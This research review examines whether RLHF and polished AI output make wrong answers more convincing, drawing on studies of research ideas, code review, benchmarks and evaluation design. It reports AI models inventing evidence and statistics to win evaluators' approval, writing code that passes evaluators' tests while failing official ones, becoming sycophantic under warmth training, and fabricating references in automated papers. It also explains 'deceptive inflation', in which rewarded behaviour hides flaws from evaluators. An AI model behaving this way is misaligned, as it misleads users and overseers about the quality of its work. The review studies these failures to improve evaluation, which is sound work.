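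On QuALITY, the model's arguments looked better after training. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument could begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. In one, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with detailed economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

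The programs became less readable, however. Incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

RLHF therefore made errors more convincing but did not always improve surface quality. This does not establish the strong form of the claim, because correctness stayed about the same and the study did not score fluency.

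### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for these experiments and found serious problems. The reward models for QuALITY received a question, two options and an argument, but never the passage. They could therefore score how plausible the argument sounded, but not whether it matched the text.

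The training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, so the model saw only a small part of it. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that they did not. On those questions the model in training had to guess, and it could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. When the researchers repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter for about 98% of questions.

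The programming set-up had a milder version of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long, so their endings were cut off. The 384-token output limit may also have encouraged dense programs, which could partly explain why the programs became harder to read.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, had the model reason before answering, and revised the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

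They also tried the new model and prompts with the original restrictions on the text. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage was essential for learning to answer correctly. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. The older model or the original prompts must therefore have contributed to that fall, which conflicts with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible.

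Chandna and colleagues reran only part of the original study. They made only exploratory checks on programming, and did not repeat the human evaluations or the experiment with the task-specific reward. Their results show that RLHF can teach correctness on this task, but not whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

Even if they did, users might still be better off. Suppose the false approval rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Each error would be more likely to be approved, but errors would be so much rarer that the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from about 24% (51% × 46.7%) to about 20% (28% × 70.2%). This is only an illustration, because the figures come from two different models.

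According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the experimental design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is reasonable for the reward models, since people who rate answers in a hurry often can't check a long source. But the human evaluators in this study could consult the passage, while the reward models could not. Evaluators' limits also don't explain why the model that wrote the answers was missing most of the text. Wen and colleagues' paper presents the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not mention these restrictions.

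The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both models the information they need. It is stronger evidence about tasks that are too hard for both the model and its evaluator. On those tasks, the model is unlikely to find the right answer and the evaluator is unlikely to recognise it, so approval depends mostly on presentation.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They add that training on feedback from users, rather than from hired raters, has led to this in deployed products.

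### Styles that cost accuracy

In the selection example, correctness falls only if the favoured style tends to go with worse answers. At least one common style, warmth, does. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and compared each model with its original version.

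The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. The table gives the increase for each set of questions.

| Questions | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
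| General trivia | 4.9 points |

The increase reached 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. In one example, a warm model comforted a sad user and agreed that the Earth was flat.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining itself was not the main cause of the warm models' errors. Length was not the main cause either, since adjusting for it only reduced the average increase to 7.0 points.

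Except for one small model that did worse on the knowledge test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. The researchers suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations models learn from, because people soften or avoid unwelcome facts. A model that learns the warm tone may also learn to soften or avoid such facts.

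This experiment shows that changing the tone alone can make answers less accurate. It does not show that RLHF makes models warmer, because it trained models on example answers rather than on approval. If people also approve more of warm answers, training on approval could cause the same loss of accuracy. But polish in general need not reduce accuracy, because the cold style also changed the surface quality of answers and did little harm.

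Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested the extreme case, in which the reward does not depend on correctness (b = 0 in the selection example). They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The average answer grew from 107 to 193 words, and citations became about 11 times as frequent, though most answers still had one or none.

Accuracy fell from 50% before training to 7% afterwards, mainly because the share of responses containing an answer in the required format fell from 90% to 11%. The reward favoured longer text than the output limit allowed, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, so the limit often cut the answer off.

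Among responses that gave a verdict, accuracy rose from 56% to 66%, but only about 35 such responses remained after training. In a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, though the 20% is based on just five answers. The results therefore don't show whether the model's legal judgment got better or worse. Its responses clearly became less useful, because fewer of them gave a verdict and a client who asks a yes-or-no question needs an answer.

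Developers would not normally use such a crude reward. But the result shows that an output can lose its usefulness without containing more false statements, because rewarded material replaces the part the user needs.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

The missing passage in the QuALITY experiment is an example of a more general problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang and colleagues, gives a theory of what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what a system has done. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author, explains it with the example of a child who would rather play than clean the house.

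The child can sweep dirt under the sofa so that the parents think the house is cleaner than it is. The paper calls this deceptive inflation. Or the child can clean properly but take detours through the living room so that the parents see the broom. The parents then have a more accurate idea of how much work the child is doing, but the cleaning takes longer and disturbs them. This is overjustification, in which the system gives up too much performance to show that it is doing well.

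The following scores are invented. Each option has a true value to the parents and a value they would estimate from what they see.

| | True value | Estimate from the living room | Estimate after checking under the sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean by the shortest route | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Clean with detours | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sweep dirt under the sofa | 3 | 8 | 3 |

If the parents reward the child based on their best estimate, from the living room, of how well the child cleaned, the child learns to hide the dirt. If they also check under the sofa, the child learns to take detours, which is much better but still not the best result. Only parents who see all of the work would reward the most efficient cleaning.

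According to Emmons, the paper's main theorem is that if the policy (the system's way of acting) that RLHF treats as best is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A simple equation explains why:

estimated value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

RLHF maximises the evaluator's estimate of a policy's value, so the policy it selects must look at least as good to the evaluator as the truly best one. If the selected policy's true value is lower, the evaluator must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy.

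Deceptive inflation and overjustification can both occur in written answers. Invented statistics in support of a wrong answer are a form of deceptive inflation, since they raise the reader's estimate of the answer without improving it. A correct answer with a long, unnecessary account of how the model reached it would be closer to overjustification, because the reader learns that the answer is sound but spends extra time on it.

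Emmons describes the theory as a "trial and error" definition, in which training reinforces behaviour that happens to raise the evaluator's estimate. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive or have any model of the evaluator's beliefs. The theorem describes perfectly optimised policies and compares them with an ideal that developers can't observe, so it identifies kinds of failure but doesn't predict how common they are.

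### When approval teaches correctness

A model trained on approval learns to give correct answers when the evaluator can check what makes an answer right and that check outweighs any preference for a misleading style. It mostly learns to appear correct when the reward depends on presentation, or when training continues after it has found ways to score well without doing the task.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, using the known answers for QuALITY and the full set of tests for APPS, and the results support the first part. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than under the approval-based rewards. But human approval rose only slightly or fell. On QuALITY, training had rewarded only the right choice, not the explanation, so the explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to answer "unsure". A developer who looked only at approval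 might have preferred the model trained on approval, which had learned to persuade evaluators.

Training on approval works less well on hard tasks for a second reason, besides the difficulty of checking answers. It can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. If a model is right on 30% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, a set of 16 answers will almost always include a correct one. If it is right on 1%, only 15% of such sets will. In the other 85%, even a perfect evaluator has no correct answer to choose. An evaluator who must still pick a favourite can only reward the most convincing error, unless one of the responses admits that the model does not know and the evaluator prefers it.

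## What happens when people act on polished output?

Research ideas from an AI model scored higher than ideas from human experts, but the lead disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. Similar drops appear when maintainers review code that has passed its tests and when economists check automated papers. However, few of these studies measured how hard the tasks were, and even fewer scored the writing.

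### Research ideas before and after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method.

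Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing who or what had come up with the ideas. Other experts had already rated the written proposals in an earlier study, using a similar form. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, proposal → finished project | AI ideas, proposal → finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
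| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but those differences were not significant when each idea counted once. Most became significant when Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not whether they were worse.

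Reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether a method would work, and some explicitly assumed that it would. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, along with problems such as missing comparisons and high computing costs.

Some features that made a proposal attractive were impractical. In one AI idea, native speakers and cultural experts were to rate the model's output, which a reviewer called a potential major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped a human evaluation in this way from six AI ideas and from no human ideas. Leaving those six out did not change the main result.

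Random assignment kept the researchers from choosing the best ideas. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, but Si and colleagues attribute only one dropout to the idea, which was too vague. Researchers spent less time on AI ideas than on human ones (94 hours versus 113), though reviewers rated the code equally good and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

The study did not vary difficulty, since all the ideas had to be feasible within three months. Nobody scored the prose of the proposals, so the early lead may have come more from ambitious content than from good writing. The original ratings correlated only weakly with most of the later scores, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

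### Complex prose in scientific papers

Reviewers and editors often take good writing as a sign of careful research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still is one, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI assistance, they compared the words in each abstract with those in human abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those abstracts.

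They measured "writing complexity" by reversing the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43. One with 25 words and 1.9 syllables scores about 21, which counts as more complex. Longer words and sentences therefore raise a text's measured complexity. They can make prose sound learned but also make it harder to read, so the measure is close to the opposite of fluency in the sense of easy reading.

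More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. They also found it when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

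This resembles the negative correlation in the earlier best-of-16 example, where better-looking answers tended to be slightly worse. But selection could explain much of it. Authors with weaker papers may rely more on AI, and the detector probably misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily, so careless authors may be overrepresented in the "AI-assisted" group. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for field and month but acknowledge that they cannot establish causation.

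Another possible explanation is that authors may put less work into each paper when they write more of them. After authors began using AI, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, compared with similar authors who did not use it. The study did not measure how difficult the research was, and its data end before current models arrived.

On average, the reviewers gave lower scores to AI-assisted papers with more complex prose, so the prose apparently did not fool them. The finding is stronger evidence that complex prose is no longer a useful signal of quality than that it wins approval for weak work. Reviewers still have to spend time finding the flaws in weak papers.

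That time is becoming scarcer. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), the preprint server arXiv announced a stopgap limit of two papers per submitter per month in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". *Times Higher Education* reported in November that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, despite the limit.

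Moderators could see more thin papers even if the average paper has not got worse. If one paper in ten was always thin, doubling the total would double the number of thin papers. The moderators' impression is a reason to measure quality, but the submission counts cannot show that quality has fallen.

### Automated studies with weak designs

When an AI system runs a whole study, a bad decision at the start can end up in the finished manuscript. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social-science research in two ways. In one, AI agents chose the question, wrote the code, analysed the data and drafted the paper without human approval. In the other, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the research design and the decision to publish.

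Each system completed 100 runs, 25 on each of four datasets. Three experts checked whether the data could answer the question, whether the design could support a causal claim, and whether the text matched the results.

| | No human approval | Human approval and fixed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Question feasible | 37% | 83% |
| Design credible | 31% | 65% |
| Text consistent with results | 29% | 78% |
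| Critical failure | 72% | 16% |

The most common main faults in the unsupervised runs were invented references or other fabrications (21 runs) and text that misstated the results (18 runs). Readers can't see errors like these without opening the sources or comparing the text with the tables.

The fall in the critical failure rate from 72% to 16% overstates how many more good papers the supervised system produced. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person spotted a serious flaw and withheld the paper. At least 35 supervised runs had a design that was not credible, so at most 65 could have produced a sound paper, compared with 28 unsupervised runs free of critical failures. Withholding a bad paper helps the people who would have relied on it, but the researcher still doesn't have a good paper.

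In one supervised run, the system studied whether a rural health-insurance scheme in China reduced inflammation. The comparison was valid only if the insured and uninsured groups had followed similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed that they had not. Early drafts understated this problem, and the human supervisor eventually refused to approve the paper. In another run, the system used an advanced machine-learning method to study insurance and medical spending among older people. Workers often switched insurance when they retired, and some retired because they were ill, so even this method could not isolate the effect of insurance. The early drafts also overstated this result.

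A further 80 runs, 20 per version, tested the two safeguards separately and together. The failure rate was 70% with neither safeguard, 45% with human approval alone, 35% with fixed programs alone and 20% with both. Human approval therefore accounted for only part of the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues counted how often each dataset appeared in PubMed, a medical literature database, as a rough measure of how unfamiliar the dataset was to the model.

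| Dataset | PubMed results | Unsupervised failures |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty Liaoning | 2 | 88% |

The historical registers had the most failures, but there was no steady trend among the other three. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, so the gap between 64% and 88% is six papers. Unfamiliarity is also not quite the same as difficulty. The study shows that an AI system can turn a weak design into a complete manuscript, but nobody scored how well the manuscripts read, so it doesn't show whether they looked better or worse as the designs got weaker.

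### Code that passes its tests

The people responsible for a software project may reject a program that passes every test. On an open-source project, these people are called maintainers, and they decide whether to merge a proposed change (add it to the official code). They also have to maintain the code afterwards, so they care whether the change is readable, fits the rest of the code and avoids breaking other features.

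For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The changes were attempts by five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

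The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests.

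Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the original problem. Only the last two mean that the change didn't work. Poor code quality includes verbose code and a style that doesn't match the project, so some rejected changes were correct but badly presented. They are the reverse of a polished wrong answer, because they had a flaw that a human reader could see but the tests didn't check for.

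The models had one attempt each and could not revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer normally would. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do. METR did not vary the difficulty of the tasks, and the human versions of these changes averaged only about 17 lines. The gap between test results and reviews seemed to widen over time, but the trend was weak and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading model of each period.

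Passing the tests has also become less informative. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leakage of the problems into training data. A model that has seen a problem in training may score well on it without being able to solve a new one.

### Scoring code as a maintainer would

Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, built a benchmark to measure whether a code change is fit to merge. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 projects wrote the original 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet to receive any score. The others add to the score for qualities such as readability.

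One task was to create a function for warning messages and use it throughout a program. For a message with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The user would see the same text, but the solution failed a blocking criterion because it would break if somebody later changed where the new function sends its output.

Lu and colleagues report results for all 150 tasks, the 100 hardest and the 50 hardest. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, scored 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4%. Because these sets overlap, they hide how steep the fall is. The average for the easiest 50 tasks must be about

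(150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) / 50 = 87%,

and the same calculation gives 55% for the middle 50.

| | Easiest 50 | Middle 50 | Hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 87% | About 55% | 13% |

This is one of the clearest declines in usefulness with difficulty in these studies. However, Lu and colleagues do not explain how they ranked the tasks. If they ranked them by how badly AI models did, the ranking itself would produce part of the decline. They also report no separate score for how good the failed solutions looked, so the result covers only half of the weak form.

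Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter standards than version 1.1. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Cognition also put more emphasis on what it calls thoroughness. For instance, if the user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, a thorough solution fixes both. Such criteria are meant to catch solutions that "superficially address the prompt" but leave serious flaws.

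The table shows five of the eight models that Cognition tested on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The best and worst of these models were about 10 points apart on the older version and are 28 points apart on the new one. Models that seem nearly equal on smaller tasks can therefore differ greatly on larger ones. But Cognition changed both the tasks and the criteria, so the scores can't show how much of each model's fall comes from harder tasks and how much from stricter marking.

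The top score on FrontierCode 2.0 is already rising. Less than two weeks after the benchmark's launch, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

FrontierCode still only approximates a maintainer's decision. An AI judge scores some of the code quality criteria, and no maintainer reviews each new solution or has to maintain the code for the following year.

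### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to paid work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by evaluators. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

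The best score rose more than 16-fold in about a year. A 2025 claim that AI agents almost never produce acceptable freelance work is therefore badly out of date, though even the best model fell short on most projects.

These scores don't show what the failures looked like. An unusable file and a handsome design that ignores the client's instructions both count as failures. The overall percentages also don't show how success varies with difficulty, and they depend on which projects the index includes. Evaluators rather than paying clients decide whether the work is good enough, so they could miss a fault a client would discover later.

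### Bug reports to the curl project

People may have to check AI output they never asked for. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had this problem with reports of security flaws. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg complained in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) that AI could make a worthless report look credible, and that better-looking reports took longer to dismiss. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all submissions had identified a real vulnerability.

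Later in 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find many real faults in curl, which led to dozens of fixes. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports, largely to remove the incentive to send poor ones. By that spring, Stenberg said the slop had mostly given way to a large number of reports that were often very good but also took hours to handle.

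Anyone could submit a report and hope for a reward, so the early reports reflect what people chose to send more than what AI tools could do with careful use. Better models, more skilled reporters and the end of the rewards could each have contributed to the improvement. Nobody measured how hard the flaws were to find, but the case shows that the same technology can produce both convincing nonsense and useful discoveries within a short period.

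### Failures that users do not notice

Most users don't have a maintainer to check the answers they receive. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures in ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They use "fluency" to mean a user's skill in working with AI, such as refining a request or questioning an answer, not how well the AI writes.

The researchers sampled about 27,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and kept 20,969 after removing two large groups of unusual ones. AI models labelled each user's skill, the complexity of the task on a scale from 1 to 5, and any sign of failure. A failure was visible if the user gave some sign of it, such as objecting to an answer. It was invisible if the conversation seemed to end well but the user had not got what they needed.

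| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| All conversations with an invisible failure | About 21% | About 14% |

The last row is the product of the first two. Skilled users had far more failures overall, partly because they attempted harder tasks. The least skilled users had fewer failures to miss, so the difference in invisible failures is smaller than the difference in the second row.

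The link between users' skill and the visibility of failures is also partly circular. The AI models labelled users as skilled in part because those users questioned and corrected the AI, and questioning the AI also makes failures visible.

The results for complexity are less affected by this problem. Potts and Sudhof used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). Each extra point of complexity multiplied the odds of success by e^−0.517, or about 0.60. Among failures, it multiplied the odds that the failure was visible by e^−0.463, or about 0.63. Both estimates control for the user's skill and the length of the conversation.

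To see how the two effects combine, suppose a conversation at complexity 1 has an 80% chance of success and 30% of failures are visible. These starting values are invented.

| | Complexity 1 | Complexity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 20% | 66% |
| Share of failures that are visible | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of a failure that is not clearly visible | 14% | 62% |

The increase would be less steep in practice because complex conversations tend to be longer and involve more skilled users, both of which make failures more visible.

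This is evidence from real use that harder tasks bring more failures and that users give fewer signs of noticing them. It fits the experiments in which people accepted fluent wrong answers, but it does not show that good writing hid the failures, because nobody scored the writing and users may find complex answers harder to check. A user who silently gives up on a bad answer also looks the same in the transcript as one who believes it.

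The labels have limits too. An AI model estimated each task's complexity after reading the whole conversation, so a conversation that went badly may have made the task look harder. Other AI models labeled the failures, and they could have missed subtle errors. The users had chosen a free service that published their conversations, and the newest model they used was GPT-4.1 mini.

### Clear explanations of failed builds

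Software projects often use automated systems to build and test each new version of their code. When a run fails, a developer has to find the cause in a log that may be thousands of lines long. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models*, Valenzuela-Toledo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the open model Llama 3 70B explain ten such failures and asked 31 developers to rate the explanations.

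The developers agreed with each of five statements about correctness in 78% to 87% of their ratings. They agreed that the explanation was clear in 83% of ratings, and that it set out the next steps in 83%. Their ratings of clarity and conciseness did not differ significantly between simple and complex logs. But they gave higher and more consistent ratings overall to explanations of shorter logs, and Valenzuela-Toledo and colleagues conclude that the model struggled with complicated failures.

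This looks like the weak form, but the evidence is limited. With only ten logs, a real difference in clarity could easily go undetected. Correctness was also subjective, because the developers rated whether a diagnosis seemed accurate and had no confirmed cause to compare it with.

The study did not test whether clear explanations led to successful repairs. The developers saw the log beside the explanation and answered questions, but nobody applied the suggested fix and ran the build again. An explanation could therefore get the highest ratings for clarity and next steps even if it pointed developers to the wrong file.

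Selection may also have affected the ratings. Fewer than 4% of the 811 invited developers took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI tools. Participants who used automated builds in their main work gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the rest.

Ratings can also show that an explanation isn't useful, which a general question about clarity would miss. In *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), people judged explanations that GPT-4 had written for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. They thought only half were right for the intended level, compared with 79% of explanations that the researchers had picked from the web. Readers also found GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suited to their own needs. But this study, too, did not test what the readers had learned.

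A better test would have been unusually easy to run for failed builds. One developer in the survey pointed out that "you could easily try to use the recommendation" and see whether it solved the problem.

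## How can an evaluation show that quality looks better while getting worse?

An evaluation can show this by scoring the same outputs separately for writing and correctness, at several levels of difficulty, and comparing both scores with which outputs evaluators approve. An overall average can hide the decline, because better answers to easy tasks can offset worse answers to hard ones.

### The procedure

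1. Choose the tasks and sort them into levels of difficulty before anyone sees the outputs.
2. Have each model attempt every task under the same limits, and record whether each output gives an answer, abstains or breaks off unfinished.
3. Have one group of graders score surface quality and another decide whether to approve each output, without telling either group which model wrote it.
4. Obtain trusted correctness labels for a random sample of outputs at each level.
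5. Report approval, correctness, abstention and false approval for each level.
6. Test whether the approval gap grows with difficulty.

If evaluators set difficulty levels after seeing the outputs, a model's failures may define what counts as hard. For example, an old model and a new one might each have a 50% chance of solving any task. If an evaluator calls a task hard whenever the old model failed it, the old model scores 0% on hard tasks and 100% on easy ones, while the new model scores about 50% on both. The new model appears to have gained about 50 points on hard tasks and lost about 50 on easy ones, even though the two models are equally good.

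Evaluators can avoid this by basing the difficulty levels on other solvers, such as people or models outside the comparison. The choice of solver matters. In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) studied problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. Human difficulty scores closely tracked how contestants did, but measures taken from language models' solutions matched the human scores poorly. It also helps to record how hard each answer is to verify, for example as the time a competent person needs to check it.

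Unfinished outputs need to be counted separately from wrong answers because nobody can mistakenly approve a missing answer. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave mathematics problems to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models with the same length limit. The Qwen models reached the limit before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 outputs, compared with 5 of 300 for the DeepSeek models. A plain accuracy score would count all of these as wrong answers.

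Separate graders for correctness and fluency are useful because someone who knows that an answer is wrong may also mark down its prose. If nearly every output gets top marks for fluency, graders can compare pairs and choose the better-written one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that people rate outputs more consistently within a comparison than across separate ratings. Correctness can have a ceiling too. If a model gets 98% of the tasks right, there are too few wrong answers to measure false approval.

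The people who approve outputs should work under the conditions the evaluation is meant to represent, including any time limit. They should also have the material a real user would have, unlike the reward model in the disputed RLHF experiment, which was not given the passage.

When an evaluation compares two models, trusted labels should cover approved and rejected outputs from both. Yang and Hou had a panel of AI judges recheck some mathematics answers that an automatic scorer had not marked correct. The panel rechecked 93% of these answers for DeepSeek but only 31% for Qwen. DeepSeek went from 7.9 points behind Qwen to 6.9 points ahead, but we can't tell how much of this change was real because the checking was unequal.

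### Two models, one misleading average

In this invented example, an old and a new model each attempt 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. Neither abstains.

| | Easy, old → new | Hard, old → new | All, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84% → 93% | 35% → 28% | 59.5% → 60.5% |
| Approved | 85% → 94% | 45% → 60% | 65% → 77% |
| Approval gap, in points | 1 → 1 | 10 → 32 | 5.5 → 16.5 |
| Wrong answers approved | 3 of 16 → 2 of 7 | 15 of 65 → 36 of 72 | 18 of 81 → 38 of 79 |

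A developer who reads only the overall figures sees correctness rise by 1 point and approval by 12. On hard tasks, however, correctness fell by 7 points while approval rose by 15, and the false approval rate rose from 23% to 50%.

The wider gap on hard tasks comes mostly from errors being more convincing. If evaluators had still approved 23% of wrong answers, they would have approved about 17 of the new model's 72 errors instead of 36, and the gap would have been about 13 points instead of 32.

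The approval gap grew by 22 points on hard tasks and did not change on easy ones. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 7 to 37 points, assuming the outputs are independent. The rise in false approval on hard tasks is also too large to be explained by chance, with an interval of roughly 11 to 42 points.

The fall in correctness is less certain. Suppose the old model alone solved 17 of the hard tasks, the new model alone solved 10, and both solved 18. The interval for the change in correctness then runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 3. If those proportions stayed the same, an evaluator would need roughly 420 hard tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A hundred tasks can therefore be enough to show that errors have become more convincing while being too few to show that they have become more common.

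The two false approval rates are also calculated from different sets of wrong answers. A new model may fail on tasks where errors are harder to spot, which would raise the rate even if its writing had not changed. In this example, there are 55 hard tasks that both models failed. If evaluators approved 13 of the old model's answers to these tasks and 27 of the new model's, the rates are 24% and 49%, so the rate still rises when the tasks are the same.

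Wen and colleagues restricted their comparison in this way. That leaves out the 17 tasks that only the new model got wrong, so the full figures still matter to users.

The evaluator needs the surface scores to find out whether the writing improved. Suppose blind graders prefer the new model's writing on 68 of the 100 hard tasks. That preference and a confirmed fall in correctness would together support the strong form for a change between versions. They would not show that either model writes better on hard tasks than on easy ones.

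### Where trusted labels come from

| Source | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Low once somebody has written them | Untested inputs, unreadable code, mistakes in the tests |
| Experts without a time limit | Often an hour or more per output | Subtle errors, especially in convincing work |
| Real outcomes | Weeks or months | Later harm, and the influence of the user's own skill |
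| Machine-checked proofs | High to translate a problem, low to check a proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |

Real outcomes come closest to measuring actionable usefulness, but few evaluators can wait for them. The researchers who carried out AI-generated ideas, for example, spent about a hundred hours on each idea.

Experts miss errors even when they have time. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review code. The median review took about 50 minutes, but the programmers still missed many of the planted bugs. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

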